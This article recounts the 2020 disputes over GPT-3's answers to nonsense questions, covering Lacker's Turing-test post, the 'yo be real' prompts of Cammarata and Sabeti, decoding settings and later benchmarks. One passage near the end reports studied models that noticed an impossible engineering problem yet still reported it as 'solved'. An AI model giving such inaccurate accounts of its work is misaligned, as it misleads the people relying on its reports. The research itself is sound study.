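# The 2020 disputes over whether GPT-3's failures showed model limits or poor prompting

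## How GPT-3 produced text in 2020 and who could test it

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues a given piece of text. The AI company OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and began letting outside users try it that summer. Those users soon published its output, some of it fluent enough to unsettle experienced programmers and some of it absurd. Critics took the absurd answers as evidence of what the model could not do. Other users replied that the testers had given the model the wrong text to continue, and they posted sensible answers obtained with different text or settings.

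A small exchange illustrates most of the dispute. In July 2020 Kevin Lacker (2020), a software engineer with early access, published questions he had put to the model in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. When he entered the meaningless question of how many bonks are in a quoit, GPT-3 returned "There are three bonks in a quoit." Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied on Twitter that everything depends on the text before the conversation. He added a short introduction in which an AI answers normal questions and responds to nonsense with "yo be real", and he included two nonsense questions as examples. The developer and artist Arram Sabeti (2020), in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, tried the bonks question under Cammarata's introduction, and GPT-3 returned "yo be real".

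The first answer could mean that GPT-3 was unable to tell sense from nonsense, or only that Lacker's text had not prompted it to. Sabeti thought that a tester can prove GPT-3 can do something but never that it can't, because a slightly different wording may get a much better result. The best-known critics, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, answered in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) that nobody knows in advance which wording will bring the right answer. Both claims could be true, because Sabeti's is about what the model can do at all and theirs is about what a user can count on.

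### A program for continuing documents

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens of text, mostly from web pages, with the rest from books and English Wikipedia. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. GPT-3 has a fixed list of about 50,000 tokens, which OpenAI built with byte-pair encoding, a method that repeatedly merges pieces of text that often appear next to each other.

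In mid-2020, GPT-3 had been trained only to predict the next token in a stretch of text. A language model like this, with no further training to follow instructions or act as an assistant, is called a base model.

Producing text uses the same exercise. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, lay out the steps in a tutorial. The model processes all the text so far and computes a score for every token on its list. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate piece of software, the decoder, picks one token and adds it to the end of the text, and then the model scores the whole list again for the next position. The probability of a complete text is therefore a product, with one factor for each token given everything before it:

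$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Hydari and Iqbal count about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible 20-token continuations when there are 50,000 options for each token. A tester sees one or a few of them.

The decoder also never deletes a token it has produced. Once an answer about bonks begins with "There are", it is likely to continue with a number rather than an objection to the question. This may partly explain why GPT-3 answered three bonks, though nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the model to check.

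The prompt is the text that the user supplies. Lacker used the one OpenAI suggested for questions and answers. It contained five questions with their answers, including who was president in 1955 and who won the World Series in 1995. Lacker added his own questions after these, and GPT-3 supplied the answers. Each answered question in the original prompt was a few-shot example, which is a sample placed in the prompt to show what sort of continuation the user wants. Few-shot examples are part of the text that the model continues, and they don't change its parameters. GPT-3 could take in at most 2,048 tokens at a time, a limit known as its window, and Brown and colleagues found that 10 to 100 examples usually fit.

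Brown and colleagues' results on LAMBADA, a test of supplying the last word of a passage, show how much the examples in a prompt can matter. A plain language model cannot tell that the passage should end with the next word, so it also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. When the researchers rewrote the items as fill-in-the-blank sentences and put solved ones in front, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%, but with only one solved item it fell to 72.5%. So part of the original shortfall came from the model predicting the wrong kind of text. This does not explain every weak result in the paper. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did little better than chance even with a prompt full of examples.

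GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token in existing text, whether the writer was an encyclopedist, a novelist or somebody joking on a forum. Nothing in the procedure aimed at a correct answer. GPT-3 could still answer many trivia questions correctly because true statements are often the most likely continuation, but they are most likely only when the preceding text resembles the kind in which people write true things. Brown and colleagues listed the training objective among the limits of their method, noting that it weights every token equally, regardless of which predictions matter more. They thought useful systems might need to take goal-directed actions instead of only making predictions.

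In *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020), Sabeti gave the model an invented story title and author and changed only the line above them. One version announced an award-winning short story, another a story from fanfiction.net, and two more fell in between. He collected five openings for each. The award-winning versions were more polished, and the fanfiction.net versions had more spelling and grammar mistakes. Sabeti had predicted this order and judged the results himself, so the experiment is more an illustration than a measurement. Still, a system that predicts how a given kind of document continues would be expected to make such spelling mistakes, which are hard to explain in a system that writes as well as it can. It would also be expected to produce the four outputs that Sabeti discarded because they were not stories, which included a summary and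 a copyright notice.

People on both sides accepted this description of GPT-3 but drew different conclusions from it. Cammarata wrote, "It's not trying to be right," and concluded that the user has to set the scene properly. Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague of Marcus and Davis quoted in their essay, compared GPT-3 to an improv actor who never breaks character and fakes whatever he doesn't know. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model had learned how words go together but nothing about the world.

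### Temperature and the other settings

A user of OpenAI's interface chose the prompt and also chose how the decoder would pick tokens. The setting that comes up most often in the dispute is temperature, written $T$. If the model gives token $i$ the score $z_i$, the probability of picking that token is proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$. Dividing by the total over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to one:

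$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose the text so far ends with "The number of bonks in a quoit is" and only three tokens could come next, with made-up scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| three | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| two | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| zero | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

Halving the temperature squares the ratio between any two probabilities. Here "three" goes from 2.7 times as likely as "two" to 7.4 times as likely. Over many runs of this prompt, "zero" would appear about once in 11 tries at temperature 1 and about once in 63 at temperature 0.5. The tokens keep the same ranking at every temperature, so a higher setting makes an unlikely token more probable but never the most probable. At $T = 0$ the formula would divide by zero. Hydari and Iqbal explain that software usually handles this setting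 by always choosing the most probable token.

With top-p, the decoder keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, drops the others, and rescales the remaining probabilities. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed this cut-off in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because decoders without it pick from the tens of thousands of very unlikely tokens often enough to derail a text. With $p = 0.9$ and $T = 1$ in the example above, "three" and "two" together reach 0.91, so "zero" can no longer appear.

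OpenAI's interface had other controls, which the company's reference page, *Create completion*, still defines. The frequency penalty makes a token less likely the more often it has already appeared, which makes the model less likely to repeat lines verbatim. Best-of ranking generates several completions and returns the one with the highest log probability per token. Because the ranking uses the model's own probabilities, it favours a true answer only when that answer is also likely under the model.

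The interface could also display token probabilities for the chosen token and its most likely alternatives. A tester can learn much more from these than from the answer alone. When Sabeti ran the bonks question under Cammarata's introduction, "yo" had a probability of 35.91% as the first token, and the runner-up, "A", had 17.50%. He was using temperature zero, so GPT-3 chose "yo". If those figures are the probabilities at temperature 1, a user sampling at that setting would have got "yo" as the first token only a little more than a third of the time. Sabeti then typed the "A" himself, and GPT-3 completed the silly answer "A quoit has two bonks."

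### Who had access

Few people could run such checks in mid-2020. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers and offered it through an API, an interface that lets outside programs send text and receive text back. OpenAI (2020) announced the service on 11 June and invited people to request access. MIT Technology Review (2020), in *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*, described the company as "drip-feeding" the software to selected applicants in a private beta. By 22 September OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of applications, and it did not drop the waiting list until 18 November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021).

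The other way to use GPT-3 was through AI Dungeon, an online text-adventure game that ran on a modified version of the model. Players could type whatever they liked but had less control over the prompt and settings than people with beta access.

Marcus and Davis, both academics at New York University, did not have access to GPT-3. They wrote that OpenAI had put them off indefinitely despite repeated requests while making access widely available to the media, which they considered a serious breach of scientific ethics. Summers-Stay had access and ran their experiments for them, but Marcus and Davis complained that this arrangement limited them to a few examples and gave them too little time. A tester who has to work through a colleague cannot easily keep trying new wordings after earlier ones fail, and new wordings were the other side's main evidence. Anyone who replied to a published failure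 with a better prompt also needed access to test it, and Cammarata worked at OpenAI.

Unlike GPT-3 in 2020, the assistants that most people use today get further training after the prediction stage to follow instructions and answer questions. Brown and colleagues had named learning from human judgements as a promising next step, and OpenAI took it with InstructGPT, a successor to GPT-3. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, quotes the company's statement that it fine-tuned InstructGPT on data labelled by about 40 contractors. A model trained this way no longer needs to see five solved examples before it will try to answer a question.

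A good answer from a later assistant therefore doesn't show what the 2020 base model could have done with a better prompt, and bad answers from 2020 are poor evidence about current assistants. Rerunning the old tests on the old model is also no longer simple, because the GPT-3 model that Lacker questioned is not among the three that OpenAI lists, as of November 2026, for the interface that continues plain text.

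## Kevin Lacker's nonsense questions

When Lacker got access to GPT-3, he first wondered how close it came to passing a Turing test. *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, which he posted on 6 July 2020, contains 48 of his questions and GPT-3's answers. Only seven of the questions were as absurd as the one about bonks. Most of the others made sense, and GPT-3's mistakes on those are harder to blame on the prompt.

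### The prompt and the answers

Lacker began with OpenAI's default question-and-answer prompt and pointed out that he had not cherry-picked it to prove anything. Its five sample answers, written by a person, were full sentences that mostly repeated the question's wording, such as "Dwight D. Eisenhower was president of the United States in 1955." None was "I don't know" or an objection to the question. The most likely continuation in this style gives a name or number and repeats whatever the question assumed.

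Lacker did not report the temperature or how often he ran each question. A few of his questions, such as "Why?", only make sense if the previous answer was still in the prompt, so he probably left earlier exchanges in place. In that case, each answer also served as an example for the next one. By the time Lacker asked about bonks, the prompt may already have included GPT-3's answers that a foot has two eyes and the sun has one.

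| Questions | Number | GPT-3's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday common sense | 7 | All sensible |
| Which of two things is heavier | 5 | 4 right, but a pencil outweighed a toaster |
| How many eyes something has | 5 | Right for a giraffe and a spider; two for a foot, one each for the sun and a blade of grass |
| Nonsense, then "Do you understand these questions?" | 5 | An answer every time, including two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and then "I understand these questions." |
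| Obscure trivia | 5 | Right, apart from one repeated item in a list |
| US presidents between 1600 and 1700 | 4 | A name every time |
| Future sports results | 4 | A definite result every time |
| The number before a given number | 5 | 3 right |
| Ruby code and lists of numbers | 4 | Correct code twice, wrong results twice |
| Objects put in and taken out of a box | 4 | 1 right |

The common-sense answers impressed Lacker. He wrote that ten years earlier he would have assumed a human had given them. He guessed that some web page must discuss how many eyes a giraffe has, so he looked for facts too mundane for anyone to have written down, which led him to the weight comparisons.

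In all five answers about weight, GPT-3 named the object that came second in the question, which was the heavier one every time except in "a toaster or a pencil". A program that always repeated the last object would also have scored 4 out of 5. This is a simpler explanation for the mistake than Lacker's, which was that there probably isn't a web page comparing toasters and pencils. He could have checked for this pattern by asking the questions again with the objects swapped. Without that check, the five answers are weak evidence about whether GPT-3 had common sense.

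The answers about presidents before the United States existed are more informative. GPT-3 named William Penn for 1700, Richard Bennett for 1650, James I for 1620 and Elizabeth I for 1600. Penn founded Pennsylvania and Bennett governed Virginia in the 1650s, and Lacker called the answers "good guesses" because all four people had been in charge of a political entity connected with what became the United States. So the dates affected what GPT-3 wrote, but it never objected that the office didn't exist. It was just as definite about the future, naming the New York Yankees as World Series winners for 2021, 2022 and 2023, though they didn't win in any of those years.

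Asked what number comes before 1,000, GPT-3 correctly answered "nine hundred and ninety-nine". For 10,000 it answered "nine thousand and ninety-nine", and for a million "nine hundred thousand and ninety-nine". It seems to have kept the wording that worked for 1,000 and swapped in a larger unit. Lacker blamed the architecture of neural networks, which he thought was poorly suited to repeating an operation several times. The way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens may also have contributed. Lacker found a similar problem in programming, where GPT-3 wrote a correct line of Ruby code for reversing a list but put the numbers in the wrong order when he gave it eight to reverse.

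In the box questions, all three wrong answers left out a pencil. For example, Lacker described a box with a marble and a paper clip, then added a pencil and removed the marble. GPT-3 answered that a paper clip was left. It never named an object that wasn't in the box. Lacker compared this to a limited short-term memory that has trouble with more than one or two objects.

Lacker concluded that GPT-3 is "quite impressive in some areas, and still clearly subhuman in others." He warned that its behaviour can change drastically with the prompt, and that the default prompt had no examples of nonsense questions or sequential operations. He linked to Cammarata's prompt for nonsense questions and to two demonstrations by Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher who had published a large collection of GPT-3's writing. GPT-3 expressed uncertainty in one demonstration and handled a sequence of operations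 in the other. Cammarata was replying to the post, so Lacker must have added at least that link after publication, and the earliest readers may have seen a version with fewer caveats.

### A Turing test only in a loose sense

In the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Lacker was the only questioner, he knew he was questioning GPT-3, and no person answered the same questions for comparison. He expected people to get nearly all the weight comparisons right, and they surely would. Their response to the question about bonks is less certain, because someone who had just read five quiz questions with straight answers might well play along and reply "three".

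In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public online Turing test in which judges identified real people as human in only 66% of games. GPT-3.5, a successor of GPT-3, passed in 20% of games, and ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, in 22%. GPT-4 reached 49.7% with the best prompt they tried. Judges who reject a third of real people will also reject some machines for reasons unrelated to the machines' abilities, so a machine's pass rate needs to be compared with the human rate.

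Lacker advised judges to ask some nonsense questions and see whether the replies are like a human's. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports that some interrogators used a similar strategy, typing strange or eccentric things to unnerve the other party or see how it responded. Judges now find it hard to tell humans from machines whatever they ask. In the 36 games of a Finnish experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the judges' final verdict was right in 47% and wrong in 44%, with the rest undecided. The researchers had predicted that judges would do better than chance.

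### How the post became evidence of stupidity

Within weeks, several outlets used Lacker's examples to counter the excitement about GPT-3, usually without his caveats. AIwire's *OpenAI’s GPT-3 Language Generator Is Impressive* (22 July 2020) cited the answers about the foot and how to "sporgle a morgle" as "significant blind spots", without mentioning the prompt.

Freethink's *The most impressive language generator yet* credited GPT-3 with knowing who won the 1995 World Series and how long Americans live, but a person had written both answers into the prompt. The article also reported that GPT-3 "won't admit it is wrong", although none of the questions in Lacker's post challenged an answer. It paraphrased the weight question as whether a pencil is heavier than a toaster, which reverses the order of the objects and hides the pattern in GPT-3's answers.

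Mind Matters' *GPT-3 Is “Mindblowing” If You Don’t Question It Too Closely* reprinted GPT-3's answers about early presidents and its counting errors. It quoted Lacker's remark that the presidents were good guesses, but concluded that GPT-3 "just picked random well-known Western political figures of the era". "Random" is hard to defend, because all four figures had ruled either England or one of its American colonies.

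In the comments on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, Branwen complained that people kept linking Lacker's post as "proof" of GPT-3's inherent stupidity, "despite being wrong", in places like Marginal Revolution, Technology Review and Wired. The discussion was about how enthusiasts fool themselves by retrying until they get a good transcript and then sharing only that one. Branwen thought that bad prompts and settings were a bigger source of bias. Branwen argued that picking the best samples can make a success rate of one in a hundred look like certainty, while a bad prompt can turn near-certain success into one in billions, but gave no measurements for these figures.

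The main articles these three outlets ran on GPT-3 that July are less clear-cut than the complaint suggests. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* described "ridiculous howlers that reveal a total lack of common sense" without naming Lacker. A republished copy, *OpenAI's GPT-3*, follows that passage with a tweet in which Denny Britz praises an unnamed post, probably Lacker's, for its mix of impressive results and embarrassing failures. Wired's *Did a Person Write This Headline?* (Simonite, 2020) said that GPT-3 "often spews contradictions or nonsense", but the only reasoning tests it described were by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Marginal Revolution's *The case for GPT-3* (2020) was favourable and called the model "generally good at common sense".

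Branwen's complaint applies better to AIwire and Freethink than to Lacker's post. "Wrong" is too strong for the post, because Lacker printed his full prompt, reported what GPT-3 wrote in response, and warned that other prompts might do better. The mistake was to infer from his examples that GPT-3 could not have answered differently.

### Two explanations for the nonsense answers

Lacker's results can't decide whether GPT-3 was unable to tell sense from nonsense or was only continuing a text in which every question gets a confident answer. Let $r_N$ be the share of nonsense questions that a model rejects and $r_S$ the share of sensible ones. A model that can tell them apart, and whose prompt gives it a way to show this, should have

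$$r_N - r_S > 0$$

GPT-3 rejected none of Lacker's questions, whether sensible or nonsensical. This could have happened because the model couldn't tell the two kinds apart, or because it could but the prompt made objections very unlikely.

To separate the two explanations, a tester would ask the same nonsense questions after a prompt that includes examples of rejected questions. The tester would also need to ask sensible questions that resemble the nonsense, such as how many eyes a chicken has, because otherwise a model that rejects everything would get a perfect score. Token probabilities or repeated runs would show whether the model chose an answer by a wide margin. Sabeti did most of this in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, and GPT-3 then rejected most of the nonsense. Davis (2022) later raised the possibility that, with such a prompt, GPT-3 was rejecting any unfamiliar question,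 whether or not it made sense.

The missing rejections explain some of Lacker's results better than others. There is no true answer to how many bonks are in a quoit, so a model that continues the pattern has to invent one. But the question about the foot has a true answer, "Your foot has no eyes," which would have fitted the format. GPT-3 had already given a similar denial when it answered that there are no animals with three legs. The counting and box questions also had ordinary answers, so the missing rejections can't explain those errors, although worked examples might still have helped.

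After the release of ChatGPT, a commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* noted that OpenAI's standard question-and-answer prompt now used a technique similar to Cammarata's, with "Unknown" in place of "yo be real". The change suggests that OpenAI saw the original prompt as at least part of the problem.

It wasn't the whole problem, because assistants trained to follow instructions went on accepting nonsense for years. *BSBench* (2025) put 40 impossible questions to several models and found their performance far from perfect. Arena describes a larger successor, Peter Gostev's BullshitBench, which has tested more than 80 models. Three other language models grade whether each reply pushes back, and they agree roughly 80% of the time. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models accepted nonsense at least half the time until the third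 quarter of 2025. Late that year, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus began pushing back more than 70% of the time.

A model can also identify a flaw in a problem and still return an answer. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a solvable version and one made physically impossible by a changed value or assumption, such as a load that would already have collapsed the beam. The prompt didn't warn that some problems were impossible, and every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Together, three recent Claude models failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model pointed out the flaw and solved a corrected version but still reported the original as "solved", so the status alone didn't show that it had found the flaw.

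The choice of permitted answers also still matters. Yang and Wang retested four models, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking them to name and explain the defect. Three models rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three of the four also solved fewer of the valid ones.

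## Prompts that told GPT-3 it could reject a question

Lacker's prompt had no example of a rejected question, so his results didn't show whether GPT-3 could have rejected one. Nick Cammarata made a quick attempt to find out in a reply on Twitter, which led Arram Sabeti to run a larger test. In 2022, a similar prompt came up in an argument over questions that Douglas Hofstadter had published in The Economist.

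### Cammarata's introduction

According to Sabeti's account in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Cammarata wrote, "You need to tell it what the AI is and is not capable." He put an introduction before Lacker's prompt, describing a human talking with "a brilliant AI" that would answer "normal" questions and reply "yo be real" to "nonsense". He also added two nonsense questions as examples. Gwern Branwen began calling such prompts uncertainty prompts, a name that also covers prompts used to ask the model how sure it is.

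Sabeti was surprised that this worked and asked about it. Cammarata said he hadn't tried many prompts and had possibly just got lucky. The small number of tries makes the result more convincing, because somebody who tries hundreds of wordings will eventually get a sensible answer by chance. But Cammarata added a description and examples at the same time, so his result can't show which of them mattered.

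The token probabilities for the bonks question are less decisive than they look. Because "yo" had 35.91% and "A" only 17.50%, Sabeti concluded that GPT-3 was "pretty sure the question was nonsense". Together these two tokens account for 53.41%, which leaves 46.59% for all the others. A rejection in the form the prompt asks for always starts with "yo", whereas a made-up answer could start with "A", "There", "Three" or many other tokens. At temperature zero, GPT-3 rejects a question whenever

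$$p(\text{yo}) > \max_{a} p(a)$$

where $a$ stands for any other first token. "Yo" can therefore win even when GPT-3 gives more probability to all the possible answers combined. If most of the remaining 46.59% belonged to tokens that start an answer, then GPT-3 was more likely to answer the bonks question than to reject it.

Sabeti's question about the best band in the world shows how different spellings can split an answer's probability. "Yo be real" narrowly beat "The Beatles". Radiohead, Led Zeppelin, "I don't know" and "the Beatles", with a lowercase "t", ranked lower, in that order. The Beatles might well have won if both spellings had counted as one answer.

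### Sabeti's larger test

To give GPT-3 the best chance, Sabeti wrote a longer prompt with eight ordinary questions and five nonsense ones. Two of the nonsense examples came from Lacker, although Sabeti changed "sporgle" to "sporkle". He set the temperature to zero and put one new question at the end of the prompt, replacing it with the next after each answer. This kept early mistakes from influencing later answers, which may have happened in Lacker's session.

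Sabeti mainly wanted to know whether GPT-3 would treat a sensible question as sensible, even if it then got the answer wrong.

| Kind of question | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | What is the capital of California? | 10 of 10 accepted, one only after a change to the prompt |
| Less common or more complicated | How many Pizza Huts are there in California? | 8 of 10 accepted |
| Physically impossible | Can a human ride a mouse? | 6 of 6 accepted |
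| Unknowable | What have I got in my pocket? | 5 of 10 accepted |
| Random letters and numbers | i43iiu3098w09fwjij4? | 2 of 2 rejected |
| Invented words | Who farpaored the galamoord? | 2 of 2 rejected |
| Real words that make no sense together | Can you sneeze carpet jingle? | 5 of 5 rejected |
| Category errors | How much does red weigh? | 5 of 6 rejected |

In total, GPT-3 accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions and rejected 14 of 15 nonsense ones. The nonsense question it missed was how to calculate the volume of a square, and Sabeti pointed out that people make the same mistake. The difference between the two rejection rates, which was zero for Lacker's questions, is

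$$r_N - r_S = \frac{14}{15} - \frac{7}{36} \approx 0.74$$

This is strong evidence that GPT-3 had some way of telling these kinds of question apart. Sabeti also checked that it wasn't rejecting every question that resembled his category errors. GPT-3 rejected a question about how many eyes a foot has but answered that a chicken has two and a spider eight. It rejected a question about a pencil's kidneys but said that a cow has two. It also accepted questions about the area of a square and the volume of a cube.

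Sabeti's scoring was generous in places. GPT-3 accepted all six physically impossible questions but got four wrong, answering, for example, that a human can ride a mouse and that a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox. Sabeti also counted the rejection of the pencil question as a success, though he admitted that the question is technically sensible, since the answer is zero.

The unknowable questions were the hardest to score. GPT-3 answered that the New York Yankees will win the World Series in 2055, which counted as a success because it had accepted the question. When Sabeti asked for the Gmail password of Larry Page, one of Google's founders, GPT-3 replied "yo be real", which counted as an error, although most people would prefer that reply to the one about the Yankees. The prompt gave GPT-3 no examples of admitting ignorance, so its score of five out of ten is little evidence of whether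 it could recognise when it didn't know something. Sabeti suggested testing whether a model could learn the difference between ignorance and nonsense, and Ernest Davis tried something close to this in 2022.

### The rule GPT-3 picked up from the examples

GPT-3's first mistake in Sabeti's test was to reject the question "How does a computer hard drive work?" It gave "yo", the first word of its rejection, twice the probability of the next most likely option, "A". When Sabeti typed "A" himself, GPT-3 went on to explain that a hard drive stores data using a magnetic field. So it could produce a reasonable answer, but the prompt made a rejection more likely.

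Sabeti noticed that both questions starting with "How" in his examples were nonsense. He added two sensible ones, about how to change a tire and how a radio works, and asked the hard-drive question again. GPT-3 now answered that a hard drive stores data on a spinning disk, and "yo" was no longer among the ten most probable first tokens. Sabeti kept the new examples for the rest of the test and counted the hard-drive question as accepted. Without the new examples, the total would have been 28 of 36.

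The prompt had the same flaw for another word, and Sabeti doesn't seem to have noticed it.

| First word of the example | Ordinary questions | Nonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| What | 5 | 1 |
| Who | 2 | 0 |
| Are | 1 | 0 |
| How | 0, then 2 after the repair | 2 |
| Where | 0 | 2 |

Both "Where" examples were nonsense, including "Where do rocks learn to play piano?" Near the end of his post, Sabeti rewrote four of the nonsense examples as sensible questions with similar wording. GPT-3 rejected "Where do people learn to play piano?" and "Where do I learn to play piano?", but it answered "How do I learn to play piano?" with "Practice." Sabeti thought the last phrasing was probably more common. The change also removed "Where", which had appeared only in nonsense examples, a problem he had already fixed for "How".

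A question's first words can't explain all the rejections. Another nonsense example was "How many rainbows does it take to jump from Hawaii to seventeen?" Sabeti tried three sensible questions about rainbows in Hawaii, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", and GPT-3 rejected them all. But it answered a "How many" question about a chicken's eyes, so the shared words "Hawaii" and "rainbows" are a more likely cause. GPT-3 also rejected "How do you spackle a wall?", a rewrite of the question about sporkling a morgle, but only by a narrow margin. It correctly answered "What is the square root of 16?", which replaced the question about the square root of banana.

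GPT-3 wrongly rejected six of the eight rewrites. Sabeti said in his conclusion that GPT-3 had trouble with sensible questions too close to the nonsense examples, but he left the rewrites out of his totals. He also left out the five comparison questions about eyes, kidneys and shapes, all of which GPT-3 had accepted. With both groups included, GPT-3 accepted 36 of 49 sensible questions, or 73%, compared with 81% without them. That figure still depends heavily on which questions Sabeti chose. He kept rewording a question after a rejection, so some of the rewrites are repeated attempts at the same problem.

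GPT-3's rejections seem to have depended on both how strange a question was and how closely it resembled the rejected examples. GPT-3 rejected "Who does cable cheese ransack Jefferson?" although both "Who" examples were ordinary questions, and it rejected invented words that could not have been in the prompt, so it had not simply learned a list of suspicious words. But it also rejected the questions about rainbows, which were meaningful, so it had not learned to reject only meaningless questions.

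The way probability was split among possible answers may also have contributed. An answer to "Where do people learn to play piano?" could reasonably begin with many different words, while the square root of 16 has one obvious answer. When probability is spread across many openings, "Yo" needs less of it to be the most likely first word. Sabeti could have checked this by adding up the probabilities of all the sensible openings.

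The hard-drive question fits Sabeti's remark in *GPT-3* that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work. But he could fix the prompt only because he already knew the question made sense. Someone who wants GPT-3 to sort unfamiliar questions wouldn't know which rejections were mistakes.

### Asking GPT-3 how sure it was

A useful question-answering system should reject nonsense and also indicate when its answer to a sensible question is uncertain. Branwen wrote prompts in which GPT-3 began each answer with a confidence label such as "highly likely" or "remote". Branwen also suggested asking the model to double-check its earlier output.

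One user of the confidence prompt asked GPT-3 for half of 102. It answered "50.5" instead of 51, but gave the answer a suitably low confidence label, "remote". When GPT-3 kept saying it didn't know the answer to another question, the same user typed "highly likely" at the start of the answer, and GPT-3 continued with a sensible reply. The user warned that this could have been a fluke.

When GPT-3 writes a label such as "remote" before an answer, it has not yet written the answer that the label is supposed to describe. The label becomes part of the text that GPT-3 continues, so it may also make a good or bad answer more likely. To find out whether the labels carried any information, a tester would have to ask many questions and check whether answers marked "highly likely" were right more often than those marked "remote".

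Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) later studied how such wording affects answers by inserting 50 expressions of certainty, doubt or evidence into question-answering prompts, including "I'm sure it's", "I think it's" and "Wikipedia says it's". Accuracy varied by more than 80% depending on the expression. Expressions of high certainty lowered accuracy, so adding a confident label to the prompt is not a reliable way to get better answers.

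### Hofstadter's questions and the reply on LessWrong

In June 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, which included nine questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3. GPT-3's answers included the claims that the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time in October 2016, that fried eggs usually eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that a cumulonimbus cloud contains around 1,000 pieces of sound.

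Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He thought it had absorbed a huge amount of text but had no concepts. In his view, most users missed this because they asked easy questions whose answers were already in public text. He thought GPT-3 produced nonsense when a question stretched concepts until they no longer made sense, because it had nothing to draw on.

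His essay for The Economist didn't include the full prompt, the settings or the version of GPT-3 he had used. If the answers came from a single session, the first absurd answer would have made further absurd answers more likely. Some of his questions also weren't complete nonsense and, like Lacker's question about the foot, could be answered truthfully. One was how many parts a violin will break into if a jelly bean is dropped on it. GPT-3's answer was four, but the true answer is that the violin won't break.

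*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post by a user named rictic on the discussion site LessWrong, replied with a version of Cammarata's idea. Rictic told GPT-3 to answer questions about things that actually happened and to say "yo be real" to nonsense. Rictic flipped a coin to decide whether each question would be real or nonsense, made only one attempt, at the default settings, and published the complete output. The post concluded that with this prompt GPT-3 could "reliably" tell Hofstadter and Bender's nonsense from sensible questions.

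Rictic used text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The prompt had an instruction but no solved examples, which might not have been enough for the 2020 base model. So the post is good evidence that Hofstadter was too quick to infer from his nine answers that the model couldn't do better, at least if he used the same version. It doesn't show what the model Lacker used could do.

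"Reliably" is also a strong word for a single attempt, and commenters under the post reported several less successful ones. In some, the model rejected questions that were hard or unusual but not nonsense. One commenter found that text-davinci-002 rejected a question about the size of the house where the nineteenth-century writer Lysander Spooner grew up. Another got "yo be real" in reply to both an arithmetic problem with many decimal places and a question about how many cheeseburgers the president eats in a day.

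GPT-3's answers to "Who were Warren Harding's great grandparents?" varied a lot between runs. The commenter who asked about Spooner's house got "yo be real". A second commenter tried rictic's prompt and got "Amos and Abigail Harding". Further runs gave two other pairs of names and one "yo be real". One of the pairs was Harding's own parents. The first commenter then added "don't know" as a permitted reply, and GPT-3 gave that reply to this question. In another run with the same instruction but fewer earlier questions, it answered "yo be real" again.

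The second commenter reran the rest of the questions with best-of ranking over 20 completions. GPT-3 now answered five obscure or false-premise questions by stating that there was no record of the thing in question. It also answered that nobody knew whether African and Indonesian coelacanths could interbreed. The commenter concluded that GPT-3 already had the ability and that poor sampling had hidden it. That may be right, but the five replies came in a row and all began with "There is no record". Since the earlier answers stayed in the prompt, GPT-3 may partly have been repeating their wording.

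Rictic had also left out one of Hofstadter's questions, about the world record for walking across the English Channel. When the second commenter added it to rictic's transcript and used best-of ranking again, GPT-3's answer was a fictitious record of 14 hours and 45 minutes, set in 1994. The question does have a sensible reading, though, because a Sudanese refugee walked nearly the whole length of the Channel Tunnel in 2015.

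Another commenter objected that warning GPT-3 about nonsense questions makes them much easier to spot. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, commenters reported that it handled Hofstadter's examples without the "yo be real" prompt.

### Davis's test with a third option

Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and that it would reject meaningful questions if they were unusual enough. He also saw a problem with the phrase "yo be real", which in everyday speech can be a fair reply to a meaningful question if the person asking could hardly expect anyone to know the answer. By this reasoning, several of the responses that Sabeti counted as errors on the unknowable questions were not errors.

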